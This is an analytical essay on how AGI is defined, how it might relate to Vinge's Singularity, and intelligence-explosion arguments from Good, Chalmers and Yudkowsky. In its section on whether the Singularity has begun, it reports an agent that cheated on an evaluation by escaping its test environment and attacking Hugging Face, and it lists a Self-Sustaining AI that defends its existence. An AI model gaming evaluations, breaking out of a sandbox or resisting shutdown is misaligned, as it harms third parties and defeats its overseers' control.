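Morris and colleagues propose levels of AGI that combine performance with learning. They require "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. But they don't specify which tasks belong in the test or how many a system must pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the scheme has five grades of AI performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general".

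Most of these definitions no longer require physical skill. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could "grease a car" as well as read Shakespeare. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Morris and colleagues count physical ability as a gain in generality but don't require it. OpenAI's charter is less clear on this point, because it defines AGI by paid work, and much of that is physical. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, which suggests that it didn't have physical work in mind.

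In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests of AGI, including a physical one, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a system had to pass at least three of the five, so it could qualify without passing the cooking test. In 2025 Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out physical skill.

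### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to at least match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They wanted a definition that people could check item by item, so they based it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists derived it from over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that tend to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests given one-on-one follow the theory to some degree.

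From this map they take ten broad abilities, give each a weight of 10%, and add up the results into an "AGI Score", with 100% meaning AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
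| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier that day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
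| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Do simple sums or react to a signal quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The 57% means that GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 points on a list of tasks, as judged by the people who wrote the list. They expect others to apply the tasks and get somewhat different totals. The score doesn't measure what share of people GPT-5 outperformed, or how far it had come towards AGI in time or effort. At least 12 of the 30 points that separate the two models came from handling images and sound.

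The score is also for a model from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two models in August 2026, so neither figure measures current AI.

The most striking result is GPT-5's zero for memory storage. The model had full marks in mathematics, but it had no appreciable ability to keep what it learned in one session and use it in the next. Developers work around this by giving a model a very long *context window*, the text it can take into account at once, and putting everything relevant into it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one is inefficient and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

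They warn that the total could mislead. A system that scored zero for memory storage could still total as much as 90%, despite having a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten results with the total.

They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. This suggests a more basic problem with adding the scores, because strong abilities make up for weak ones in a sum. Using the weakest ability as the overall score would be no better, since both models would get zero, hiding two years of progress. No single number can show both that progress and the limits set by the weakest abilities, so the profile of separate scores is more useful.

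The "well-educated adult" standard is also stricter than it sounds, because full marks require mastery of every task and most well-educated adults are weak at something. Someone deaf from birth could lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, want to settle such questions by testing people. They criticise earlier benchmarks, including this one, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with human performance. They propose ten faculties of their own, including attention, learning and social cognition. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests as the AI, which would then receive a percentile for each faculty.

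This gives the numbers a clearer meaning, but a system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would be well above the average person. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real share is higher, but even if scores were normally distributed and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about one person in eleven.

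### Do human tests work on machines?

A short test can tell us a lot about a person because someone who does well on one set of problems will probably do well on others, including many that the test left out. That correlation holds for people, but Mitchell warns that a machine with a good score may be unable to do what a person with the same score could do. Its training data may also have included the test questions or similar ones.

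The AGI Score partly avoids this problem because it tests many abilities separately. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise testers to reword questions, and they treat success on a given set of examples as necessary but not sufficient for an ability. Their results still support Mitchell's warning. GPT-5 got full marks in reading and mathematics but zero for storing new memories, a profile that would be a rare medical case in a person. If strong results in mathematics don't predict even a minimal ability to store memories, they may not predict untested abilities either.

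Failures are therefore easier to interpret than successes. An AI that can't do something most people can do has a gap in its abilities, whatever the explanation, but passing a test shows only that it can pass that test until someone checks it on real tasks. Morris and colleagues wrote that researchers should first evaluate whether psychological tests suit machines, since many may not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person.

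Other critics doubt that the tests work even for people. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan is among those who think intelligence tests reflect what a culture values at the time. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which were out of reach for nearly everyone a few centuries ago, but this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural". In her view, different abilities can interfere with each other. Young children's minds change fast, which makes them quick learners but poor long-term planners.

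Goldfeder and colleagues similarly use chess to suggest that people are specialists in the things they evolved to do. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can beat him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory.

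They are right about the limits, but they are mostly objecting to the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, and a machine at that level would matter just as much under another name. Gopnik's point is more serious for anyone who relies on total scores. If abilities trade off against each other, a high score on all ten may be much harder to reach than progress on any one of them suggests.

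Testers must also decide whether tools count. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit this is a little like judging a person more intelligent because she has a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues treat search tools as another contortion that can hide a missing memory. A model with a good external notebook might pass a memory test under the first rule but fail it under the second.

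### Which definitions require self-improvement?

The table uses the Competent level from Morris and colleagues because it is the closest match for most other definitions. It also includes the threshold that ARC Prize added to Chollet's definition.

| Definition | Human-level or superhuman? | Performance or learning? | Physical skill? | Ability to improve AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Neither; a scale with no human mark | Both | Not required | Not required |
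| Chollet | Human-level, in learning efficiency | Learning | Not required | Not required |
| OpenAI's charter | Above human, at most valuable work | Performance | Unclear | Not named; AI research is one kind of valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues | Human-level: the median skilled adult, on most tasks | Performance, including at learning new skills | Not required | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Human-level: a well-educated adult | Mostly performance; one ability in ten is storing new information | Not required | Not required; they call this Recursive AI |

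None of the five definitions requires an AI to be able to improve AI. OpenAI's charter comes closest, because AI research is valuable work. But a system could outperform people at most valuable work and still be a poor AI researcher. Morris and colleagues mention recursive self-improvement only in a list of things some people speculate AGI might do.

A system that meets one of these definitions might still be able to do AI research, and how likely that is depends on whom it has to match. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. If AI research is among the tasks it masters, a Competent AGI would be at least as good at it as the median AI researcher. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult. Most well-educated adults couldn't design a better AI system, so an AGI by this definition might be no more useful in AI research than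 a graduate in an unrelated field.

At least one published definition of AGI requires self-improvement, but only at its highest level. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) sets out three levels of AGI, and a system at Level 3, "Ultimate AGI", must be able to "fully self-evolve without any human intervention" once it has a goal. A Level 2 system can replace people in many tasks, but building one still takes human effort. The definition alone is no reason to think that anyone who reaches Level 2 will also reach Level 3.

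## Whether AGI and the Singularity can occur apart

Someone who says that AGI and the Singularity are the same event could be making any of three claims:

- The two terms mean the same thing.
- AGI will cause the Singularity.
- The two will come so close together that the difference does not matter.

If AGI would cause the Singularity, the two must be separate events, because nothing causes itself. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* separates them by calling AGI the Singularity's "primary catalyst". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* also separates them, saying that people usually treat AGI as a milestone that could come before the Singularity.

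Even a far-fetched case of either event occurring without the other refutes the claim about meaning. It weakens the claim about cause much less, because that claim concerns what AGI would normally lead to. Whether the claim about timing holds depends on the length of the gap and on who is judging it. A three-year gap would hardly matter to a historian in 2200, but it would matter a great deal to a government that needed time to pass a law.

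### AGI without the Singularity

One possible case of AGI without the Singularity comes from Vinge, who mentions a "far-fetched possibility" that people could build a human-equivalent mind on hardware less powerful than a brain, if they were willing to accept one that was "literally slow". If that mind thought as well as a good engineer but at a hundredth of the speed, a design that takes the engineer a year would take the machine a century. Building such a mind would be a historic achievement but would barely change the pace of progress.

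Whether the slow mind counts as AGI depends on the definition. Speed is one of the ten abilities in the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues, so the slow mind would lose up to ten points and narrowly fail. Chollet's definition measures how much practice a system needs, regardless of how long the practice takes, so the slow mind could pass.

Vinge thought a slow mind was unlikely. He expected the software to take many false starts while hardware kept improving, so computers would be well ahead of the brain by the time anyone got the software right. The first human-equivalent mind could run fast from the start. This argument is reasonable if software is what limits AI. But AI companies now build their best models with about as much computing power as they can afford, and the first AGI may need nearly all of it.

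In that case the obstacle would be cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AGI does the work of one engineer but costs $10 million a year to run, while the engineer costs $500,000. Nobody would run a million copies. If the AGI's cost halves every year, it will match the engineer's after about 4.3 years, because 2^4.3 is about 20. If the cost falls tenfold every year, this will take about sixteen months. High cost would therefore delay the Singularity without preventing it, and the length of the delay would depend on how fast the cost fell.

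Even a cheap, fast AGI would not be the Singularity just by being generally intelligent. The world already has about eight billion generally intelligent people. A machine of the same ability would matter more than one additional person because people might be able to copy it, speed it up or improve it. Anyone who expects AGI to lead to the Singularity is relying on those possibilities, which the definitions of AGI do not require.

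Of the definitions of AGI, the one in OpenAI's charter comes closest to Vinge's Singularity, because a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would arguably already be the greater-than-human intelligence he had in mind. But that work might not include scientific research, so such a system could do most of the work in the economy while people still made the scientific discoveries.

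### The Singularity without AGI

The clearest example would be biologists finding a way to raise children far more intelligent than anyone now alive. Technology would then have created greater-than-human intelligence without AGI or any other AI.

Brain-computer interfaces are a less clear case. Vinge thought that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, though it would need a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. A woman who used such an interface to think better than any unaided person would not be an AI. But as the computer took over more of her thinking, it would become harder to say whether she was still a person using a powerful tool or had become part of an AI.

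Networks raise a similar problem. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the computer systems of the time would probably have broken under their own complexity without the "group mind" of USENET, an early network of online discussion groups where administrators helped one another. That group mind consisted of people, whereas Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that Musk saw the beginning of the Singularity in a network of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users.

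If such a network became more intelligent than any person, it might count as an AGI when tested as a single system, even if none of its agents would pass alone. But conversation between the agents is not enough to show that the network is that intelligent. A forum with a million members is not a million times as intelligent as one member, and it may have worse judgment. Musk would need to point to hard problems that the network had solved and no person could.

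The most important case is an AI that does AI research well but fails ordinary human tests. Hendrycks and colleagues define seven kinds of AI separately and write that some of them "can arrive before or after AGI". The definitions below are theirs, and the last column follows from comparing each with their definition of AGI:

| Type | What it can do | Must it also be an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic | No; expertise in biology might be enough |
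| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on systems such as power grids | No; expertise in computer security might be enough |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence | No |
| AGI | Match or exceed a well-educated adult's range and level of ability | Yes, by definition |
| Recursive AI | Do all of AI research and development, and produce much better AI, without human input | Probably not |
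| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest | Almost; "virtually" leaves room for a few gaps |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones | Almost; it would also need physical skill and low running costs |

AI research consists largely of reading, mathematics and programming, so a Recursive AI might work only with text. Such an AI would lose 20 points on the AGI Score for lacking sight and hearing, and another 8 for the parts of working memory that use images and sounds, so it could score at most 72%. A child could beat it at solving a drawn maze. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless think a Recursive AI could lead to superintelligence.

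A lack of long-term memory would be a more serious handicap than blindness. Research projects last for months, and a system that forgot each day's work might never finish one. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Written notes might make up for the missing memory, as they do for people with amnesia. If they don't, a Recursive AI would need a real long-term memory, and the lack of one is the largest gap between GPT-5 and AGI.

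A Recursive AI that did research only as well as people do would bring about the Singularity, in Vinge's sense, once it had designed something more intelligent than people. The AI could presumably also design successors that see and hear, in which case AGI would be a by-product of the Singularity and not, as is usually claimed, its cause.

### The case that they would coincide

Vinge expected little or no gap between human-level and superhuman machines. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings "shortly thereafter". In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he called it "only a small leap" from machines as smart as humans to machines smarter than any human. People often credit him with answering "Yes, but only briefly" to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.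 That line is not in the 1993 essay, but it is a fair summary of his view.

None of these remarks explains why the leap should be small, but a partial explanation is that the human level has no special significance for a machine. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, but engineers can give a computer more room and more power. This is a reason to expect machines to pass the human level eventually, though we can't infer from it how long the next improvement would take.

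A better argument for a short gap is that AI's abilities are uneven. Suppose that AGI requires a machine to match people at every ability on a list, and let *T*ᵢ be the date when AI first matches people at ability *i*. AGI then arrives on the latest of these dates, max(*T*ᵢ), when AI matches people at its weakest ability. By then it will already have matched people at every other ability on the list and, if it has kept improving, surpassed them.

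For example, suppose AI reaches the human level at one of ten abilities each year from 2021 to 2030. When it becomes an AGI in 2030, it would be "human-level" only in the last ability, because it would have been improving beyond the human level in the other nine for between one and nine years, or five years on average.

GPT-5's uneven scores are consistent with this. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current AI systems as narrower than well-educated people but "far smarter on some specific tasks", so giving GPT-5 a normal human memory would not give it a normal human mind.

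If this argument works, an AGI in the strict sense would already be a greater-than-human intelligence, so the Singularity would begin no later than its arrival. The Singularity could also come first. A machine that outthought every living scientist but could not tell whether two rhythms were the same would meet Vinge's criterion for the Singularity without yet meeting Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

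However, a machine can surpass people in most abilities without surpassing them overall, which weakens the argument. Suppose a machine writes programs a thousand times faster than a person but judges which results are worth pursuing no faster or better than a person does. If judgement takes up a third of the work, the machine can do the whole job at most three times faster. Hendrycks and colleagues' engine comparison therefore counts against treating their AGI as superhuman from the start.

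The argument also depends on a strict definition of AGI. The Competent level of Morris and colleagues covers only most tasks, so a machine could reach it while several of its abilities were still below human level. In the imaginary timeline, if AGI required only seven of the ten abilities, a machine would qualify in 2027, three years before it met the strict definition. A more lenient definition is therefore likely to lengthen the gap between AGI and the Singularity.

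### Has AGI already arrived?

If AGI has already arrived and the Singularity has not, the two are separate events, and the gap between them is at least as long as the time since AGI arrived.

In *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that AGI had arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. As Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, explains, they judge AI by three tiers of evidence:

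- The Turing-test tier asks for basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier asks for gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier asks for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They think the best language models have met the Turing-test and expert tiers. They do not require the superhuman tier, because few people would meet it either.

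Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not entail general intelligence. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about how many gaps a general intelligence may have. A woman who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury is still generally intelligent in the ordinary sense, which supports the more lenient view of Chen and colleagues. But she would fail the stricter standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

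OpenAI revived the question when it launched its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that he believed the model met the bar for AGI, and that Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adds that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

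Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious and declared that AGI had arrived. Brockman reshared his remarks and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", which is too vague to test. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and said that Astra met only one or two of Marcus's ten criteria.

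OpenAI's charter gives a firmer standard, and the published results do not show that Astra meets it. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate multi-step work. These figures come without human scores, so they do not show whether Astra outperforms people, but they make it hard to assume that Astra is "highly autonomous" across most valuable work.

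If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI has existed since at least February 2026. Either the Singularity had also begun by then, or the gap between the two had already lasted at least eight months by October, and "only briefly" must mean longer than that. If AGI began with Astra, the gap is still too short for us to conclude much. If Marcus is right, there is no gap to measure yet.

### Has the Singularity already begun?

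Altman (2025) opens *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then writes that humanity is "close to" building superintelligence. If superhuman intelligence is only close, the Singularity has not yet begun by Vinge's definition.

Altman described something more gradual. He wrote that scientists were already using AI to do AI research faster, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from an AI that updates its own code without people. In his account, the Singularity happens "bit by bit" as people get used to one wonder after another. This is close to Kurzweil's accelerating change, despite the talk of an event horizon. Altman also predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, although the future beyond an event horizon is supposed to be unpredictable.

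By July 2026 Altman was saying in a podcast interview, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). Musk had said at the start of the year that "we have entered the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). Yet *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (The Star, 2026) reports that in January he expected AI smarter than any human only by the end of that year or the next.

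Neither man was using the word in Vinge's sense. They also put the Singularity before AGI. Altman's 2025 essay refers to "something close to AGI", which implies that AGI had not arrived although the takeoff had started. Musk had moved his prediction for AGI from 2025 to 2026. If they are right by their own definitions, AGI cannot have started the Singularity.

In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, similarly wrote in *Import AI 477* that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", because AI was beginning to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously (Clark, 2026). Autonomous discoveries are better evidence than a general sense that progress is fast. But people make discoveries too, so Clark's evidence fits Vinge's definition only if the discoveries required greater-than-human intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, more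 cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity".

Some people took a security breach in July as further evidence. To cheat on an evaluation, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the Singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself. His second condition is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call Self-Sustaining AI, which could exist without either AGI or superhuman intelligence.

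TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) notes that the agent was pursuing a benchmark people had set and did not build a successor, but also that nobody intervened for a week. The incident is alarming evidence about security, but it would be evidence of greater-than-human intelligence only if no human attacker could have done the same.

Several researchers rejected the larger claim. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that Altman himself did not believe it, since his forecasts put the necessary abilities years away. Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." That is true in Vinge's sense of the term, but it assumes without argument that Kurzweil's sense is wrong. TechCentral reports both remarks.

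In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus considers several definitions of the Singularity. He argues that AI has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off, and that people have not merged with it through brain interfaces. He also treats the Singularity as a step beyond an AGI that can do anything an expert can, and current AI is far short of such an AGI. This last argument is weaker than the others because it assumes that AGI must come first. A text-only Recursive AI might produce superhuman minds while still failing many of his tests.

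Bostrom raised the possibility that nobody would notice the Singularity beginning. According to The Week, he compared it to falling into a black hole, where a person can cross the event horizon while everything around them seems unchanged. If the Singularity is a point of no return, then life seeming normal is poor evidence that we haven't passed it. By the same reasoning, Altman could not know that we have. Vinge's definition avoids some of this difficulty, because people can look for problems that a machine solves and no person can.

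Huang says AGI has arrived, but he dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up", according to The Week. If he is right on both points, AGI has occurred without being the Singularity or, so far, causing it. If Huang is right about AGI but Altman and Musk are right about the Singularity, the two have arrived within a year or two of each other. In that case, however, the Singularity would be fast technological progress with people still in charge, and greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge thought would end the human era, could still be many years away.

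## The argument from human-level AI to a runaway

The usual reason for expecting AGI to bring on the Singularity is that a machine able to build a better machine would start a chain of them. I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in a single paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
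2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn.
5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good left the fourth step unstated. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

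The third step seems to hold if the machine designs better than all its human makers working together, because it could then design something better than anything they could make, including itself. But Good compares the machine with one person at a time, and thousands of people work on a modern AI system. A machine could outdo each of them without outdoing the whole group. Running many copies of it would be enough to outdo the group, if anyone could afford them.

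A bigger problem for anyone starting from AGI is that Good starts with a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Such a machine is already a superintelligence, so by Vinge's definition the Singularity would have begun before it designed anything. Good had set a lower threshold in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM lecture, where the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" to design a better one. That threshold concerns only skill at design, so being an AGI is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it.

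### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers began from a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, which is close to AGI. Chalmers uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
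3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

Vinge's Singularity would arrive with AI+, so the argument from AGI to the Singularity needs only the second premise, while the runaway also needs the third. Chalmers cautiously took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a person could accept every premise and still expect AGI to come twenty years before AI+.

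For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. John Searle and others object that a computer copy of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The premise would be harder to defend if a non-physical process were shown to drive human behaviour and no machine could reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for such a process but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

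The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He points out that biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at sex does not give people more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer is not clearly extendible either, since beyond some point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

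An opponent can reply that the human level is a ceiling, either on intelligence itself or on what people can build. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the upper limit of intelligence. A ceiling on what people can build is harder to dismiss for a system that learns mainly by imitating people, because it has few examples of thinking better than ours. In mathematics and games, though, a program can check its own attempts, so it doesn't need human examples. The premise is fairly strong, but the word "easily" is its weak point, because if the next improvement takes ten times as much computing power, people could extend the method in principle and still wait years for AI+.

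The third premise relies on Good's chain of machines, each designing a better one. Let δ be the gain in intelligence from the maker of the first AI+ to the first AI+ itself. Each machine must produce a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ. This requires what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

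The thesis fails if returns diminish, because an endless series of better machines need not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one 5% more intelligent again, then 2.5%, and so on. No machine in this series is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, and an average person in his place would have invented nothing of importance. The example shows that a gap in ability can decide whether someone succeeds at a particular task. But it is little evidence that each further step above Turing would bring as large a gain, and nobody has yet observed a chain of ever more intelligent designers.

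There is no agreed scale on which "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning. Chalmers admits that even if the argument works on one measure, rescaling that measure, perhaps with a logarithm, could make the argument fail. He asks for a measure that fits our intuitions, but he also shows that the argument doesn't need "intelligence" at all. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. Programming skill might then explode while wisdom or the ability to make peace stayed the same.

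In this version, the chain could start with a system well below human level if that system could improve itself, though Chalmers doubts that such systems exist.

### Defeaters

Chalmers lists four kinds of defeater:

- disasters, such as a global war that ends technological progress
- shortages of energy, money or other resources
- disinclination, if people or machines don't want to build the next machine
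- active prevention, by legal, financial or military means

Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, was the most likely reason for a runaway not to happen. But when he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Machines might also refuse to build successors if they were intelligent enough to see that doing so was against their interests. A single AI+ that badly wanted successors might overcome these obstacles, Chalmers writes, but only if it came first, because other AI+ systems could otherwise hold it back.

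In a reply to Chalmers, Prinz (2013) objected to several steps of the argument but thought the most serious problem was that a disaster may end human life long before anyone creates the singularity.

Chalmers notes that shortages could count either as defeaters or as signs that the system never had the ability. If a lack of computer chips is a defeater, it would prevent the runaway, but his conclusion would still be true because it only covers cases without defeaters. His argument therefore establishes at most that we should expect a runaway if nothing prevents it, and a forecast also has to consider what might prevent one.

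### From an argument to a growth rate

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the proportionality thesis into a question about investment. A machine puts mental work into improving itself and gets back a greater ability to do such work. The outcome depends on the size of the return, and he describes three possibilities.

In an "intelligence fizzle", the return grows only with the logarithm of the work. With base-ten logarithms, a million units of work would return six units, and reinvesting those six would raise the return to about 6.000003. In an "intelligence combustion", AI behaves like the world economy, where people reinvest what they gain and growth stays roughly exponential. Yudkowsky associates this view with Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would double at intervals of between a month and a year. In an "intelligence explosion", machines improve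 themselves far faster than human institutions ever could, because people have never been able to reinvest their gains in bigger or faster brains.

Yudkowsky favours the explosion hypothesis, partly because of human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence does not seem to require exponentially more effort. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also comes from natural selection, which may face different obstacles from a research laboratory.

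He also uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show why delay matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons, and the total doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons came late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had reached the same ratio on their own, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return on each step determines whether a chain reaction grows, but its speed depends as much on the delay between steps.

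Economists who study research have a standard measure of such returns, *r*, which is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. For example, if researchers have put 1,000 person-years into a program and the next 1,000 make it four times as capable, input has doubled once and capability twice, so *r* = 2. In practice, "capability" usually means efficiency, or how little computing power the software needs to reach a given result.

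Now suppose that AI does all the research, that the supply of AI labour grows in proportion to capability, and that nothing is lost when many researchers work at once. To double capability, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But after each doubling there is twice as much labour to do that work. Each doubling therefore takes

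2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, this gives:

| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 40 months | All further doublings fit within 41 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 75 months | All further doublings fit within 110 months |
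| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.83 | 12, 13.8, 15.9, 18.4 | 21 years | Growth keeps slowing |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years | Growth keeps slowing |

A runaway requires *r* to be above 1, but close to that threshold the starting speed can affect how long a large gain takes more than *r* does. At *r* = 0.83 there is no runaway, and a thousandfold gain takes 21 years if the first doubling takes twelve months. If the first doubling took three months, the same gain would take about five years, which is sooner than at *r* = 1.2 with the slower start.

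The same formula applies to an older argument that Chalmers calls the "speed explosion". In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined human-level machines designing faster computers to run on. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own time, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and an infinite number of them fit into four years. The formula gives this halving in the limit as *r* grows without bound, so the argument assumes that the next doubling is never harder to find than the last.

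### Where the model breaks down

No program can become infinitely capable, as the series for *r* = 2 implies for month 41, so the series must fail before then. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the time to train a leading AI model at about three months. With *r* = 2, the sixth doubling would have to take 2.1 months, so after some 34 months and a 32-fold gain, new models would have to appear faster than anyone could train them. Developers can fine-tune an existing model much more quickly, so training time would slow the growth rather than stop it.

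Delays in training would slow the process long before physical limits did. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software alone could raise *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it, by about 13 orders of magnitude, or 43 doublings. At *r* = 2, the series would reach the last of these doublings in its final minute.

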